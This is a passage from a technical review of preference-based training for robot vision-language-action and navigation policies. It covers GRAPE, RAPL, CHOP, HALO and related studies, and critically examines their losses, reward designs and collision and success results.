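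$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(\zeta_w,\zeta_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\zeta_w$ is the preferred trajectory and $\zeta_l$ the rejected one, both from the same starting state. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is OpenVLA after supervised fine-tuning, which means further imitation of demonstrations. This is the DPO loss with a trajectory in place of a reply. A trajectory's probability under the policy is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so each logarithm becomes a sum over the $T$ steps of the run:

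$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,l)}$$

Small changes in the probability of each action compound over a run. If training makes each action in a preferred 70-step run 1% more probable, the whole run becomes about twice as probable, since $1.01^{70}\approx 2$. If it also makes each action in the rejected run 1% less probable, that run becomes about half as probable.

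The loss raises the probability of every action in the preferred run, including any clumsy ones. It also can't distinguish the policy's skill from chance. In the original DPO derivation, the policy chooses the entire reply, but a robot chooses only its own actions. If a bottle slips by chance in one run and not in the other, TPO still attributes the difference to the policy. In tabletop tasks, such chance differences may average out over a moderate number of runs. Near pedestrians, this would probably take many more runs, because people's behavior varies much more than the movement of bottles.

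### Ranking without human judges

Zhang and colleagues considered human comparison of runs too slow and expensive, so a computer ranks the runs by a weighted sum:

$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1 R_{\mathrm{self}}(\zeta)+\lambda_2 R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)+\lambda_3 I_{\mathrm{success}}(\zeta)$$

The last term, $I_{\mathrm{success}}$, is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. $R_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the run. It favours runs whose actions the model gave high probability, and it tends to favour short runs because each extra action lowers the total.

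$R_{\mathrm{ext}}$ comes from staged costs. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a plate and placing it there. Other vision models pick out key points in the images, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, writes a cost function for each stage from those points. The costs can cover collisions or the length of the path, depending on what the engineers want. With $S$ stages and a cost of $C_i$ for stage $i$,

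$$R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)=\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i}$$

so a high cost in any one stage drags down the whole score. Costs of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 give $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

The weights are 0.01 for the model's own likelihood, 0.01 for the staged costs and 2 for success. Zhang and colleagues chose them so that the three terms would contribute comparably, but the formula seems inconsistent with that aim. If no cost is negative, $R_{\mathrm{ext}}$ can't exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.01 to the total, while success adds 2. The staged costs could then affect the ranking only of runs that were otherwise almost tied. Tests without them gave clearly worse results, so the code may have scaled them differently.

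Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The current model attempts each task five times.
2. The computer scores every run with the formula above.
3. The best and worst runs of each task form a preference pair.
4. Engineers train the model on these pairs for one pass with the TPO loss.
5. The updated model attempts the tasks again, and the next round begins.

The preference set for the real robot contained only 30 runs, while the supervised stage used 320 demonstrations. The 30 runs came from 75 that the fine-tuned model made on 15 tasks, which is consistent with one pair per task.

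GRAPE is often a reference point for offline preference alignment of VLA models, although its training is offline only within each round. The policy being trained generates the runs, and each round replaces them with newer ones. People choose the objective and the cost thresholds, but a program compares the runs. GRAPE therefore fits the repeated-batches category in the opening section's table, except that a program takes the person's place.

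### What GRAPE achieved

Zhang and colleagues used a real Franka arm to test each model ten times on each of 30 tasks. Four tasks were familiar, and the others changed the objects, the background, the wording or the type of movement. The comparison included Octo, another general robot policy, and a version of OpenVLA trained with step-wise DPO.

| Model | Success on four familiar tasks | Success on all 30 tasks |
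|---|---|---|
| Octo, supervised | 20% | 5.7% |
| OpenVLA, supervised | 45% | 32.3% |
| OpenVLA, step-wise DPO | 50% | 39.3% |
| GRAPE | 67.5% | 50.3% |

Overall, the method succeeded in 151 of 300 attempts and step-wise DPO in 118 of 300, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the familiar tasks alone, they succeeded in 27 and 20 of 40 attempts, and chance could produce a gap of that size. Still, gaining 18 percentage points over supervised OpenVLA from 30 selected runs is impressive.

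In Simpler-Env, a simulator for robot arms, average success rose from about 29% to 43.1% after the first round, 44.8% after the second and 44.9% after the third. Most of the gain therefore came from the first batch of the model's own runs, and refreshing the data added less than two points. Even the first batch consisted of recent runs by the model being trained, so these results don't show that old data is enough. In LIBERO, another simulator, the reported improvement over supervised OpenVLA was only about 7%.

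The quality of the ranking also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues paired a random successful run with a random failed one, average success in Simpler-Env was 34.6%, compared with 43.1% when they used the full score. With the staged costs removed from the score, it was 36.8%. So knowing which runs succeeded was not enough to get most of the benefit, and it mattered which successful run the model was trained to prefer.

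The collision results are the most relevant to safety. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions for safety, efficiency and task completion by changing the cost thresholds, and compared them with supervised OpenVLA:

| Model | Collisions, real | Success, real | Collisions, simulated | Success, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, supervised | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| GRAPE for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
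| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

The paper's headline figure is a 37% reduction in collisions, the average of a 44% relative cut on the real robot and a 31% cut in simulation. Part of the reduction comes from greater competence at the tasks. On the real robot, training only for task completion lowered the collision rate by 15 percentage points, and adding the safety costs lowered it by another 9. In simulation, the safety costs accounted for most of the reduction. Better task performance doesn't guarantee fewer collisions, since the efficient version collided more often than the supervised model on the real robot.

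The robot still collided in 30% of its trials, which is not safe by any ordinary standard, although the tests deliberately placed obstacles in its way. The collisions were with objects, and the paper gives no collision rates for Octo or for step-wise DPO. GRAPE also combines collisions with its other objectives in a single score, unlike SafeVLA, which treats safety as a separate constraint. The results show that automatic preferences can move a VLA model towards a safety goal without anyone watching it, though task success fell by a few points.

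### What 20 human rankings can do

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that collecting 200 human preference rankings for a single robot task took about a day. Their method, RAPL, needs only 20.

The usual approach trains a reward model to map images directly to a score, so the model must learn what matters in the image and how much it matters at the same time. Tian and colleagues used human rankings only to learn what matters. A person ranks videos of the robot in groups of three, and training adjusts a vision network until videos the person considers alike have similar internal representations. The reward for a new video is how closely its frames match those of a video the person liked. Optimal transport pairs the frames of the two videos to minimize the total mismatch.

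The test on a real arm used diffusion policies that take no language instructions, so they are not VLA models. Each policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of several ways to do the task. Users wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and take a fork by the handle and set it down gently in a bowl. After 20 rankings per task, the learned reward was used to generate 200 synthetic rankings, and the policy trained on these with DPO. The user then judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of the objects.

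| Training data | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 human rankings, RAPL | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 human rankings, ordinary reward model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 60 human rankings, ordinary reward model | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

RAPL performed about as well as a method given five times as many human rankings, though with 15 trials per task a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 means little. With 20 rankings, the ordinary reward model barely changed the robot's behaviour and seemed to worsen it on the fork task, so a small preference set can do harm if the method uses it badly.

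In one simulated task, a robot had to push objects to a goal while keeping itself and the objects out of a forbidden zone, a constraint similar to a navigation rule. A reward that measured only progress towards the goal gave high scores to runs that cut through the zone. RAPL's reward did not, and the resulting policy succeeded about 80% of the time, as often as one trained with the true reward. A program stood in for the human and ranked videos by the true reward, so its rankings were more consistent than a person's would be. In a separate task with a simulated arm, success rose from about 45% with 25 such rankings to about 70% with 150.

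The demonstrations already included the preferred grips, and the original policy sometimes used them, so the number 20 is easy to overinterpret. The rankings only had to make the policy favor some of its existing grips over others, and would not have taught it a grip it never used. Rankings would likewise not teach a robot to wait for a pedestrian to pass if it had never done so.

### Preferences over the robot's own descriptions

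Some VLA models are hierarchical. A language module turns an instruction such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into a short description of a sub-task, and a second module turns that description into movements. The descriptions could help a bystander see what the robot is about to do, but only if they match its movements. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, used preference training to improve the match.

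The scheme borrows from GRAPE. The model produces several movements for the same scene, each with a description, and a separate network scores how well each description fits its movement and the image. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates form a preference pair. Only the language module learns from these pairs, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. People don't rank the candidates, though the scoring network learned from movements that people had described.

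The average error in the predicted movements hardly changed, from 0.164 before preference training to 0.163 after. On a standard measure, word overlap between the model's descriptions and the human ones fell from 0.405 to 0.300, while similarity in meaning stayed at about 0.98. Wulff and colleagues present this as performance comparable to supervised training without its costly annotation. But the preference stage started from a model that had already learned from those annotations, and it lasted only 100 training steps, so the similar movements are not surprising. The evaluation was also open-loop, on recordings held back from training. It did not test whether the model would push blocks any better or be easier for people to follow.

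### Offline and online training on the same task

GRAPE shows that preference training on a policy's own runs can work, but not whether fresh runs are better than old ones. Testing that requires training the same model both ways on the same task. Simulators are good for this comparison because they can reset the scene exactly and run hundreds of attempts in parallel. But the reward in simulation usually comes from a program that checks whether the task is complete. These experiments can measure the effect of on-policy data in repeatable tasks, but not the value of a person watching the robot who notices something the program doesn't check.

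In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA with PPO, GRPO and DPO on a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it in a receptacle. PPO and GRPO are online methods that differ mainly in how they assign credit to actions.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from each situation. The advantage $\hat A$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and the loss is

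$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the robot took it, and $\varepsilon$ here limits how far one update can go. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the loss gives no further encouragement to a good action once its probability has risen by 20%. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The policy makes several attempts, and in the simplest form of the method, the advantage of each is its reward minus the average of the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every action in the successful ones gets 0.75 and every action in the others gets −0.25.

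The DPO version trained on a fixed set of trajectories with the TPO loss from GRAPE. PPO did better than GRPO and DPO, which both struggled to learn the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly because of distribution shift and because the reward was sparse. The robot earned points only for reaching certain stages, which made many pairs of trajectories hard to tell apart.

The second reason makes the comparison less clear, because GRAPE's own ranking uses richer information, which Liu and colleagues left out to give all the methods the same reward. GRPO also trained on fresh runs and still did poorly, so on-policy data alone can't explain PPO's success. Each result is based on only two random seeds.

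Later work suggests that GRPO's failure was not inevitable. *D-VLA* (2026) compared GRPO and PPO on π0.5 in a similar simulated task, using three training systems. GRPO clearly learned, reaching between 59% and 79% success during training, but PPO did better on all three systems, reaching between 74% and 86%. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on PPO, and notes that practice in simulation reduces the need for further expert demonstrations.

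Liu and colleagues then compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning in conditions that the model had not trained on. PPO's advantage was large when the starting positions changed or an object moved mid-attempt, and moderate for unfamiliar objects and instructions. It had no clear advantage when the surfaces, textures or image quality changed. The moving-object test is the most similar to a pedestrian stepping into the robot's way, so PPO's advantage there is encouraging. However, the simulator moved the object at random, whereas a pedestrian's movement depends partly on what the robot does.

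### A trained network as the expert

Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-OPD*, used a scheme like DAgger, with a second VLA model as the expert. The student attempts a task in simulation. At every step, the teacher gives the probabilities of the actions it would have taken there, without controlling the robot. The student's reward for its action is

$$r_t=-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{tea}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

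where $s_t$ is the situation and $\pi_{\mathrm{tea}}$ is the teacher. If the student gave its action a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is about −2.3. If both gave it 50%, the reward is zero. This gives feedback on every action, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one signal at the end of an attempt.

On LIBERO, a student that had seen one demonstration per task succeeded 48.9% of the time. Training on its own attempts (on-policy data) with the teacher's labels raised this to 87.4%, and further GRPO training raised it to 93.4%, just below the teacher's 93.9%. The best of four other models trained on 50 demonstrations per task reached 87.9%, but the models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. In RoboTwin2.0, a simulator for two-armed tasks, the student started with 1,000 demonstrations per task but succeeded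 only 45.2% of the time. Training with the teacher's labels raised this to 71.1%, compared with the teacher's 74.0%. This is stronger evidence for the value of on-policy data, because the student already had plenty of demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations doesn't include all the training the method depends on, because the teacher had itself learned by reinforcement learning over many attempts in simulation. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such an expert and argue that these are increasingly available.

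Offline training also made the student forget earlier skills. As it improved on new tasks from recorded demonstrations, its success fell almost to zero on two unrelated object tasks and dropped substantially on two spatial ones. Students that trained on their own attempts kept much more of their earlier ability. If navigation models behave the same way, engineers who fine-tune a robot on recordings from one building should retest it in the other buildings where it operates.

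It is unclear whether a human teacher could match these results. A person who corrects a robot usually shows one right action and can't supply probabilities for all the others. Zhong and colleagues tested single-action labels from their network teacher on a simulated hammering task, and these led to the lowest final success rate of the three training objectives they compared. They think the student committed to single actions too early and stopped exploring. The test covered only one task and one teacher, but it suggests that some of the benefit came from the teacher's probabilities, not only from labelling the situations the student itself reached.

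### The same comparison in language models

The cleanest comparisons of offline and online preference training come from language models, where researchers can keep the loss, prompts and reward the same and change only the age of the data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they replaced the copy of the model that generated the replies with the newest one. They never replaced it in the offline version, replaced it after every update in the online version, and replaced it every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the semi-online versions.

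| Training | Maths problems (Math500) | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | Instructions (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved results about half as much as online DPO. Semi-online training came close to fully online training in most tests. On ArenaHard, a new copy of the model every 10 updates was not quite enough, but training with one every 5 updates scored 49.8. In maths, a new copy every 100 updates worked as well as one at every update, though the same interval made training on ordinary instructions unstable.

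GRAPE's later rounds added almost nothing, in apparent conflict with these results, but they are weak evidence about how frequently renewing the data would affect a VLA model. The offline condition here corresponds to GRAPE's first round, since the starting model produced the data in both cases. But GRAPE gathered only five runs per task in each round, and its model may have been close to the limit of what it could learn from so few. Lanchantin and colleagues renewed their data far more often and used many more prompts.

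For robots, the success of semi-online training is the more useful finding. If it carries over, engineers could collect runs for a day, retrain overnight and keep most of the benefit of on-policy data. The robot would not have to learn while it moves among people, and engineers could check each new version before deploying it. Action Preference Optimization, which trains VLA models on recordings of human takeovers, is compatible with this schedule.

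*Humanline*, also from 2025, argues that online methods outperform offline ones because they happen to reflect the distorted way people perceive probabilities, not because their data is newer. It reports that offline training can match online training when this distortion is built into losses such as DPO and GRPO. If so, the online advantage in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests may come partly from a weakness in the standard DPO loss, which a better loss could fix without new data.

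Neither result settles the question for robots, because a robot's policy affects which situations it encounters, whereas a chatbot's prompts don't depend on its policy. Using a better loss function can make fuller use of the recorded data, but it can't add data about situations that weren't recorded.

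## Navigation experiments with recorded human preferences

The most relevant evidence on offline preference alignment comes from mobile robots, because robot arms rarely have to avoid people. The two main studies, CHOP and HALO, trained navigation models on people's judgements of scenes from recorded drives. The models then steered real robots past pedestrians without further training.

### The recorded drives

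Both studies use SCAND, a public dataset of robots being driven considerately around people. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair et al., 2022) describes how four people steered a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal around a university campus in Texas with a joystick, walking about two metres behind the robot. The team recorded 138 drives, totalling 8.7 hours and 25 miles. They chose busy times, including two game days outside the football stadium. The labels include 27 passages through large crowds but only six blind corners, where someone might suddenly appear.

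Behaviour cloning treats the recorded path as the only right answer, but a considerate driver often has several good options. Karnan and colleagues trained a network to tell two of the drivers apart on the same route, given ten seconds of data at a time. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they conclude that there is more than one considerate way to drive. The test used only four held-out drives, so the network may partly have picked up differences unrelated to style.

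Plain imitation of these recordings already works in simple encounters. Fourteen participants stood in a Spot robot's path or walked towards the robot, and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. The imitation policy averaged 4.71, and a standard planner with no social rules averaged 2.89. Preference training therefore has to improve on a fairly good starting point, at least when there is one pedestrian and plenty of room.

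### Four paths for every scene

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, added human preferences to 187,920 scenes from SCAND. Each scene consists of a camera image and the short path that the robot drove next. They collected the preferences as follows:

1. A computer rotates the recorded path to the left and to the right by random angles, which gives two alternatives of the same shape.
2. An annotator marks whether the robot should have kept further left, further right or neither.
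3. The computer adds a fourth path on that side, at random longer or shorter than the original. If the annotator chose neither side, it lengthens or shortens the recorded path.
4. Annotators see the paths two at a time, drawn over the image, and pick the safer or more appropriate one. They can also answer "both bad" or "no preference".

Four paths make six pairs, so the dataset has 1,127,520 comparisons. Eight annotators judged the paths, with two working independently on each scene. The two agreed 79.3% of the time, compared with about 73% for the people who ranked InstructGPT's replies. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Together with the 79.3%, this implies that annotators would agree by chance about 26% of the time. A choice between two paths would give about 50%, so the figures probably refer to a question with at least four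 possible answers, where 79.3% agreement is harder to reach than on a choice between two.

Every alternative is a variation on a path that a careful driver took. The annotators could favour a shorter path, the closest option to slowing down, but they could not choose for the robot to stop and wait unless the driver had done so.

### Two ways to use the same judgements

The simpler method, CHOP-SFT, counts how many comparisons each path won and trains the policy to copy the winner. The loss is the squared distance between the policy's predicted path $\tau_\theta$ and the winning path $\tau^\star$, $\|\tau_\theta-\tau^\star\|^2$. This is ordinary imitation with a better target, but it does not use people's judgments of the other three paths.

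CHOP-RFT keeps all the comparisons. Seneviratne and colleagues first train a reward model $R_\phi(I,\tau)$, which scores a path $\tau$ drawn over an image $I$, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each waypoint on the path draws on visual features from a few places in the image, so the score can depend on what lies along the route. On recordings that it had not trained on, the reward model gave the higher score to the path people preferred 83% of the time. The policy then trains to minimise

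$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RFT}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-R_\phi(I,\tau_\theta)+R_\phi(I,\tau_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\, d(\tau_\theta,\tau_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the path that a frozen copy of the original policy would take and $d$ is half the average squared distance between the two paths' waypoints. The second term does not depend on the policy being trained, and only makes the loss readable as an improvement over the original. The third does the job of the KL penalty in InstructGPT. The policy outputs a single path, so training can follow the slope of the reward directly and does not need PPO.

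CHOP-RFT is on-policy only in that the policy generates new paths during training. The images were recorded before training, and no person looks at the new paths.

The experiments covered GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. Only OmniVLA is a VLA model, since GNM and ViNT are navigation policies without language. For each model, Seneviratne and colleagues also trained a baseline to copy the paths that the SCAND drivers took. CHOP-SFT used the same images and differed only in which path it copied, so comparing it with the baseline isolates the effect of the human judgements.

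### Results on recorded images

The open-loop test used 25 held-out recordings. Each model predicted a path for every image, and a laser scan from the same moment showed how close that path came to an obstacle. A gap smaller than the robot's width counted as a near-collision.

| Model | Training | Near-collisions | Distance from preferred path | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Baseline | 5,529 | 1.95 m | 2.16 m |
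| GNM | CHOP-SFT | 2,219 | 0.81 m | 2.99 m |
| GNM | CHOP-RFT | 2,156 | 0.80 m | 3.03 m |
| ViNT | Baseline | 5,192 | 1.81 m | 2.25 m |
| ViNT | CHOP-SFT | 3,848 | 1.32 m | 2.51 m |
| ViNT | CHOP-RFT | 3,497 | 0.89 m | 2.60 m |
| OmniVLA | Baseline | 2,453 | 0.63 m | 2.76 m |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-SFT | 897 | 0.32 m | 3.03 m |
| OmniVLA | CHOP-RFT | 845 | 0.31 m | 3.16 m |

Averaged over the three models, near-collisions fell by 49.7% with CHOP-SFT and by 53.1% with CHOP-RFT. Every model improved on every measure. Distance from the preferred path somewhat overstates the improvement, since CHOP-SFT trains on this kind of target. Near-collisions and clearance are fairer measures because they are based on laser scans, which were not used in training. OmniVLA began with fewer than half as many near-collisions as the other two and still had the largest relative reduction.

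### Results on a walking robot

For the closed-loop test, in which a robot's actions affect what it encounters next, Seneviratne and colleagues ran the models on a four-legged Ghost Robotics Vision60. In the first scenario, a pedestrian approached in an open indoor space and blocked the direct route. The second took place in a corridor with glass walls and pillars, with pedestrians coming from either side. In the third, the robot had to pass two people in turn between rows of desks. The path-following software had no obstacle avoidance of its own, so it could not correct a bad path predicted by a model. They tested three models, each with three kinds of training, five times per scenario, for a total of 135 runs.

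The baselines reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, the CHOP-SFT models in 22 and the CHOP-RFT models in 25, gains of 28.9 and 35.6 percentage points. Collisions and safety interventions, counted together, fell by an average of 46.4% across the three models with CHOP-SFT and 80.1% with CHOP-RFT. Pooling the events of all three models gives reductions of 44% and 78%.

These results are strong evidence that offline preferences help, because the tests used a real robot among moving pedestrians and the models had learned nothing from their own runs. The gain over the baselines is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between 22 and 25 successes could easily be. OmniVLA, the only VLA model, went from 4 successes in 15 runs to 11 with CHOP-SFT and 12 with CHOP-RFT. Its collisions and interventions fell from 11 to 1 and 2, respectively.

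The results are still far from good enough for a robot to work unattended. The better version of CHOP failed to reach the goal in 20 of 45 runs, and someone had to be ready to intervene.

Two entries in CHOP's results can't be right as printed. In the first scenario, OmniVLA with CHOP-RFT has a success rate of 40% and an average path completion of 0.20. Two complete runs out of five would bring the average to about 0.40 even if the other three never left the start. The paper's claim that CHOP-RFT improved path completion by 42.9% is based partly on this entry. If the success rate is correct, the improvement was somewhat larger. In the glass corridor, GNM with CHOP-RFT averages 1.10 events per run, which would be 5.5 events in five runs, but the total must be a whole number. Neither error is big enough to change the overall finding.

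### Where the two tests disagree

A model's improvement on recorded images poorly predicted how much safer it became on the robot. The next table compares the reduction in open-loop near-collisions with the collisions and interventions in the real runs. The real-run figures are per-run averages, summed over the three scenarios.

| Model and training | Open-loop near-collisions | Real events, baseline | Real events, after CHOP | Goals reached in 15 runs |
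|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM, CHOP-SFT | −59.9% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3 → 8 |
| GNM, CHOP-RFT | −61.0% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 3 → 9 |
| ViNT, CHOP-SFT | −25.9% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2 → 3 |
| ViNT, CHOP-RFT | −32.6% | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2 → 4 |
| OmniVLA, CHOP-SFT | −63.4% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4 → 11 |
| OmniVLA, CHOP-RFT | −65.6% | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4 → 12 |

With CHOP-SFT, ViNT had about a quarter fewer near-collisions in open-loop tests on recorded images, but its events per run on the robot, summed over three scenarios, rose from 2.8 to 3.0. That is one extra event in 15 runs, so safety probably did not improve. Events fell from 1.0 per run to zero in the open space, as the open-loop result would suggest, but rose from 1.0 to 1.8 in the glass corridor and from 0.8 to 1.2 between the desks.

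For ViNT, CHOP-RFT did only slightly better than CHOP-SFT on recorded near-collisions, but it had no collisions or interventions on the robot. Distance from the preferred path would have predicted the robot result better, as it fell by 27% with CHOP-SFT and 51% with CHOP-RFT. The same measure was a poor predictor for GNM. GNM's distance fell by 59% with either method, but in the glass corridor it still averaged 1.20 events per run with CHOP-SFT and 1.10 with CHOP-RFT, compared with 1.40 for the baseline.

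A policy can also drive poorly and still have few events. ViNT with CHOP-RFT had no collisions in its 15 runs but reached the goal in only four of them. The OmniVLA baseline had no events in the open space because it covered only 24% of the route on average.

Each average comes from five runs, so any one of them could change a lot if the researchers repeated the test. The glass corridor may be a more systematic problem, because laser beams pass through glass and the open-loop score could therefore count a path into a glass wall as clear. The open-loop test also starts each prediction from a position that a human driver had reached, whereas on the robot the model has to continue from wherever its last path took it.

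### What the annotators could not judge

The CHOP annotators saw one still image per scene. A still image shows where a cyclist is but gives little idea of how fast the cyclist is moving or whether a pedestrian is about to turn. A path that seems to leave enough room could lead to a collision two seconds later, and one that seems to run straight at someone could be safe if that person is walking away.

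No robot drove the three alternative paths, so the annotators had to imagine what would happen along them, including how the people in the image would react. The laser-scan test has the same limitation because it measures the whole path against the obstacles' starting positions.

The paths were also short and began where a careful driver had put the robot, so the preferences contain little information about how a model should recover once its errors have compounded.

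CHOP discards the answers "both bad" and "no preference" before training. This makes sense for a method that learns from pairs with a winner, but "both bad" is the answer most relevant to safety. Without it, the reward model never learns to recognize when every available path is unacceptable and the robot should stop.

### HALO

An earlier method from the same group, *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), kept some of this information. The group labelled about 107,000 images from 25 SCAND drives and added about 33,000 images of its own, including roughly 100 short clips that stop just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour. SCAND consists almost entirely of successful driving, so these clips gave the model examples of what to avoid.

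Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each image: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving poorly. They did not compare paths. To save time, they could keep their previous answers as the recording advanced and change them only when the scene changed. The first four questions are about what the robot can do, which differs slightly from what it should do, but the method treats the answers as preferences.

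The next step turns these answers into a ranking of actions. An action is a forward speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$. The driver's recorded action serves as the reference, $(v^*,\omega^*)$, unless the annotator reported danger. In that case the reference becomes a correction, typically a lower speed with a sharp turn. The computer builds a grid of five speeds and five turning rates around the reference and scores each speed by how close it is:

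$$P(v)=\frac{e^{-|v-v^*|/T_v}}{\sum_{v'}e^{-|v'-v^*|/T_v}}$$

It scores turning rates in the same way and multiplies the two scores. The temperature $T_v$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance from the reference. With five turning rates one step apart and a temperature of one step, the reference gets 50% of the probability, its neighbours 18% each and the outer two 7% each. The annotators' answers change the temperatures so that a direction they favour gets at least 95%. As printed, the formula gives the same score to actions equally far to the left and right of the reference, so favouring one side would need a separate temperature for each side.

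The scores put all 25 actions in order, and the reward model learns to reproduce that order. It uses the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings:

$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{R_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{R_k}}$$

where $R_j$ is the reward of the action in place $j$. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the actions, then the best of those left, and so on. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 67% and the second 73%, so the full order has a probability of 49%. One ranking of 25 actions replaces 300 separate comparisons.

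A ranking alone would have the same weakness as CHOP's pairs. HALO therefore multiplies the scores by a factor that is higher when more of the four manoeuvres are possible and negative when the annotator reported danger. An extra term in the loss trains the reward model towards these scaled scores, so the model can learn that a whole situation is bad. The term has little weight, and HALO does not test how much it contributes.

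The reward model takes only the camera image and the proposed action as input, not the destination, so Seneviratne and colleagues added terms for the distance and direction to the goal. They used the combined reward to train policies by offline reinforcement learning, with the existing algorithms IQL and TD3-BC. They also added it to the dynamic window approach (DWA), a classical planner that compares many combinations of speed and turning rate at every step and picks the one with the best score.

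The tests used a wheeled Clearpath Husky robot, which had supplied none of the training data. The scenes were a crosswalk with pedestrians, a pavement in low light and an indoor hallway with glass walls. The comparison included the learned camera-based policy VANP, policies trained on a hand-written reward, and the standard DWA planner. The hand-written reward and DWA both used a laser scanner. Each method had ten runs in each scene, and a run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

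| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Glass hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| HALO reward in the DWA planner | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Hand-written reward, TD3-BC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard DWA planner | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| VANP | 60% | 60% | – |

The comparison between the two IQL policies is the most informative because they differ mainly in the reward. The policy trained with the learned reward succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, while the one trained with the hand-written reward succeeded in only 6, even though the hand-written reward used laser measurements. Human judgements of recorded images clearly helped here, although a better hand-written reward might have narrowed the gap. The poor results with TD3-BC show that a good reward does not guarantee a good policy.

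HALO outperformed the standard planner only in the hallway, where the laser scanner failed to detect the glass and the planner collided. In the other two scenes, the planner did as well as HALO or slightly better. The paper's headline improvement in success rate of at least 33.3% matches the relative difference between HALO and VANP at the crosswalk, where HALO succeeded in eight of ten runs and VANP in six.

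HALO's failures on the robot resemble the gaps in what its annotators could see. Seneviratne and colleagues report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, lost sight of it and turned back into it. The training data came from robots of different sizes, and HALO accounted poorly for the Husky's width. HALO could also fail in changed lighting at a place where it had succeeded before, and the researchers often could not tell why. A person walking beside the robot would immediately notice an obstacle it had lost sight of, but a policy with a memory or a wider camera view might too.

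### Human judges against written rules

People may not be the best source of preference labels when the only aim is to avoid collisions. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with program-generated labels for a robot driving through a simulated crowd of six pedestrians. The program compares two short driving segments and labels the one without a collision as better. If both or neither contain a collision, it chooses the one that made more progress towards the goal, with less confidence if the robot spent more time too close to someone. The recordings came from a mediocre policy that collided in 23.6% of its runs, so unlike SCAND they contained many failures to learn from.

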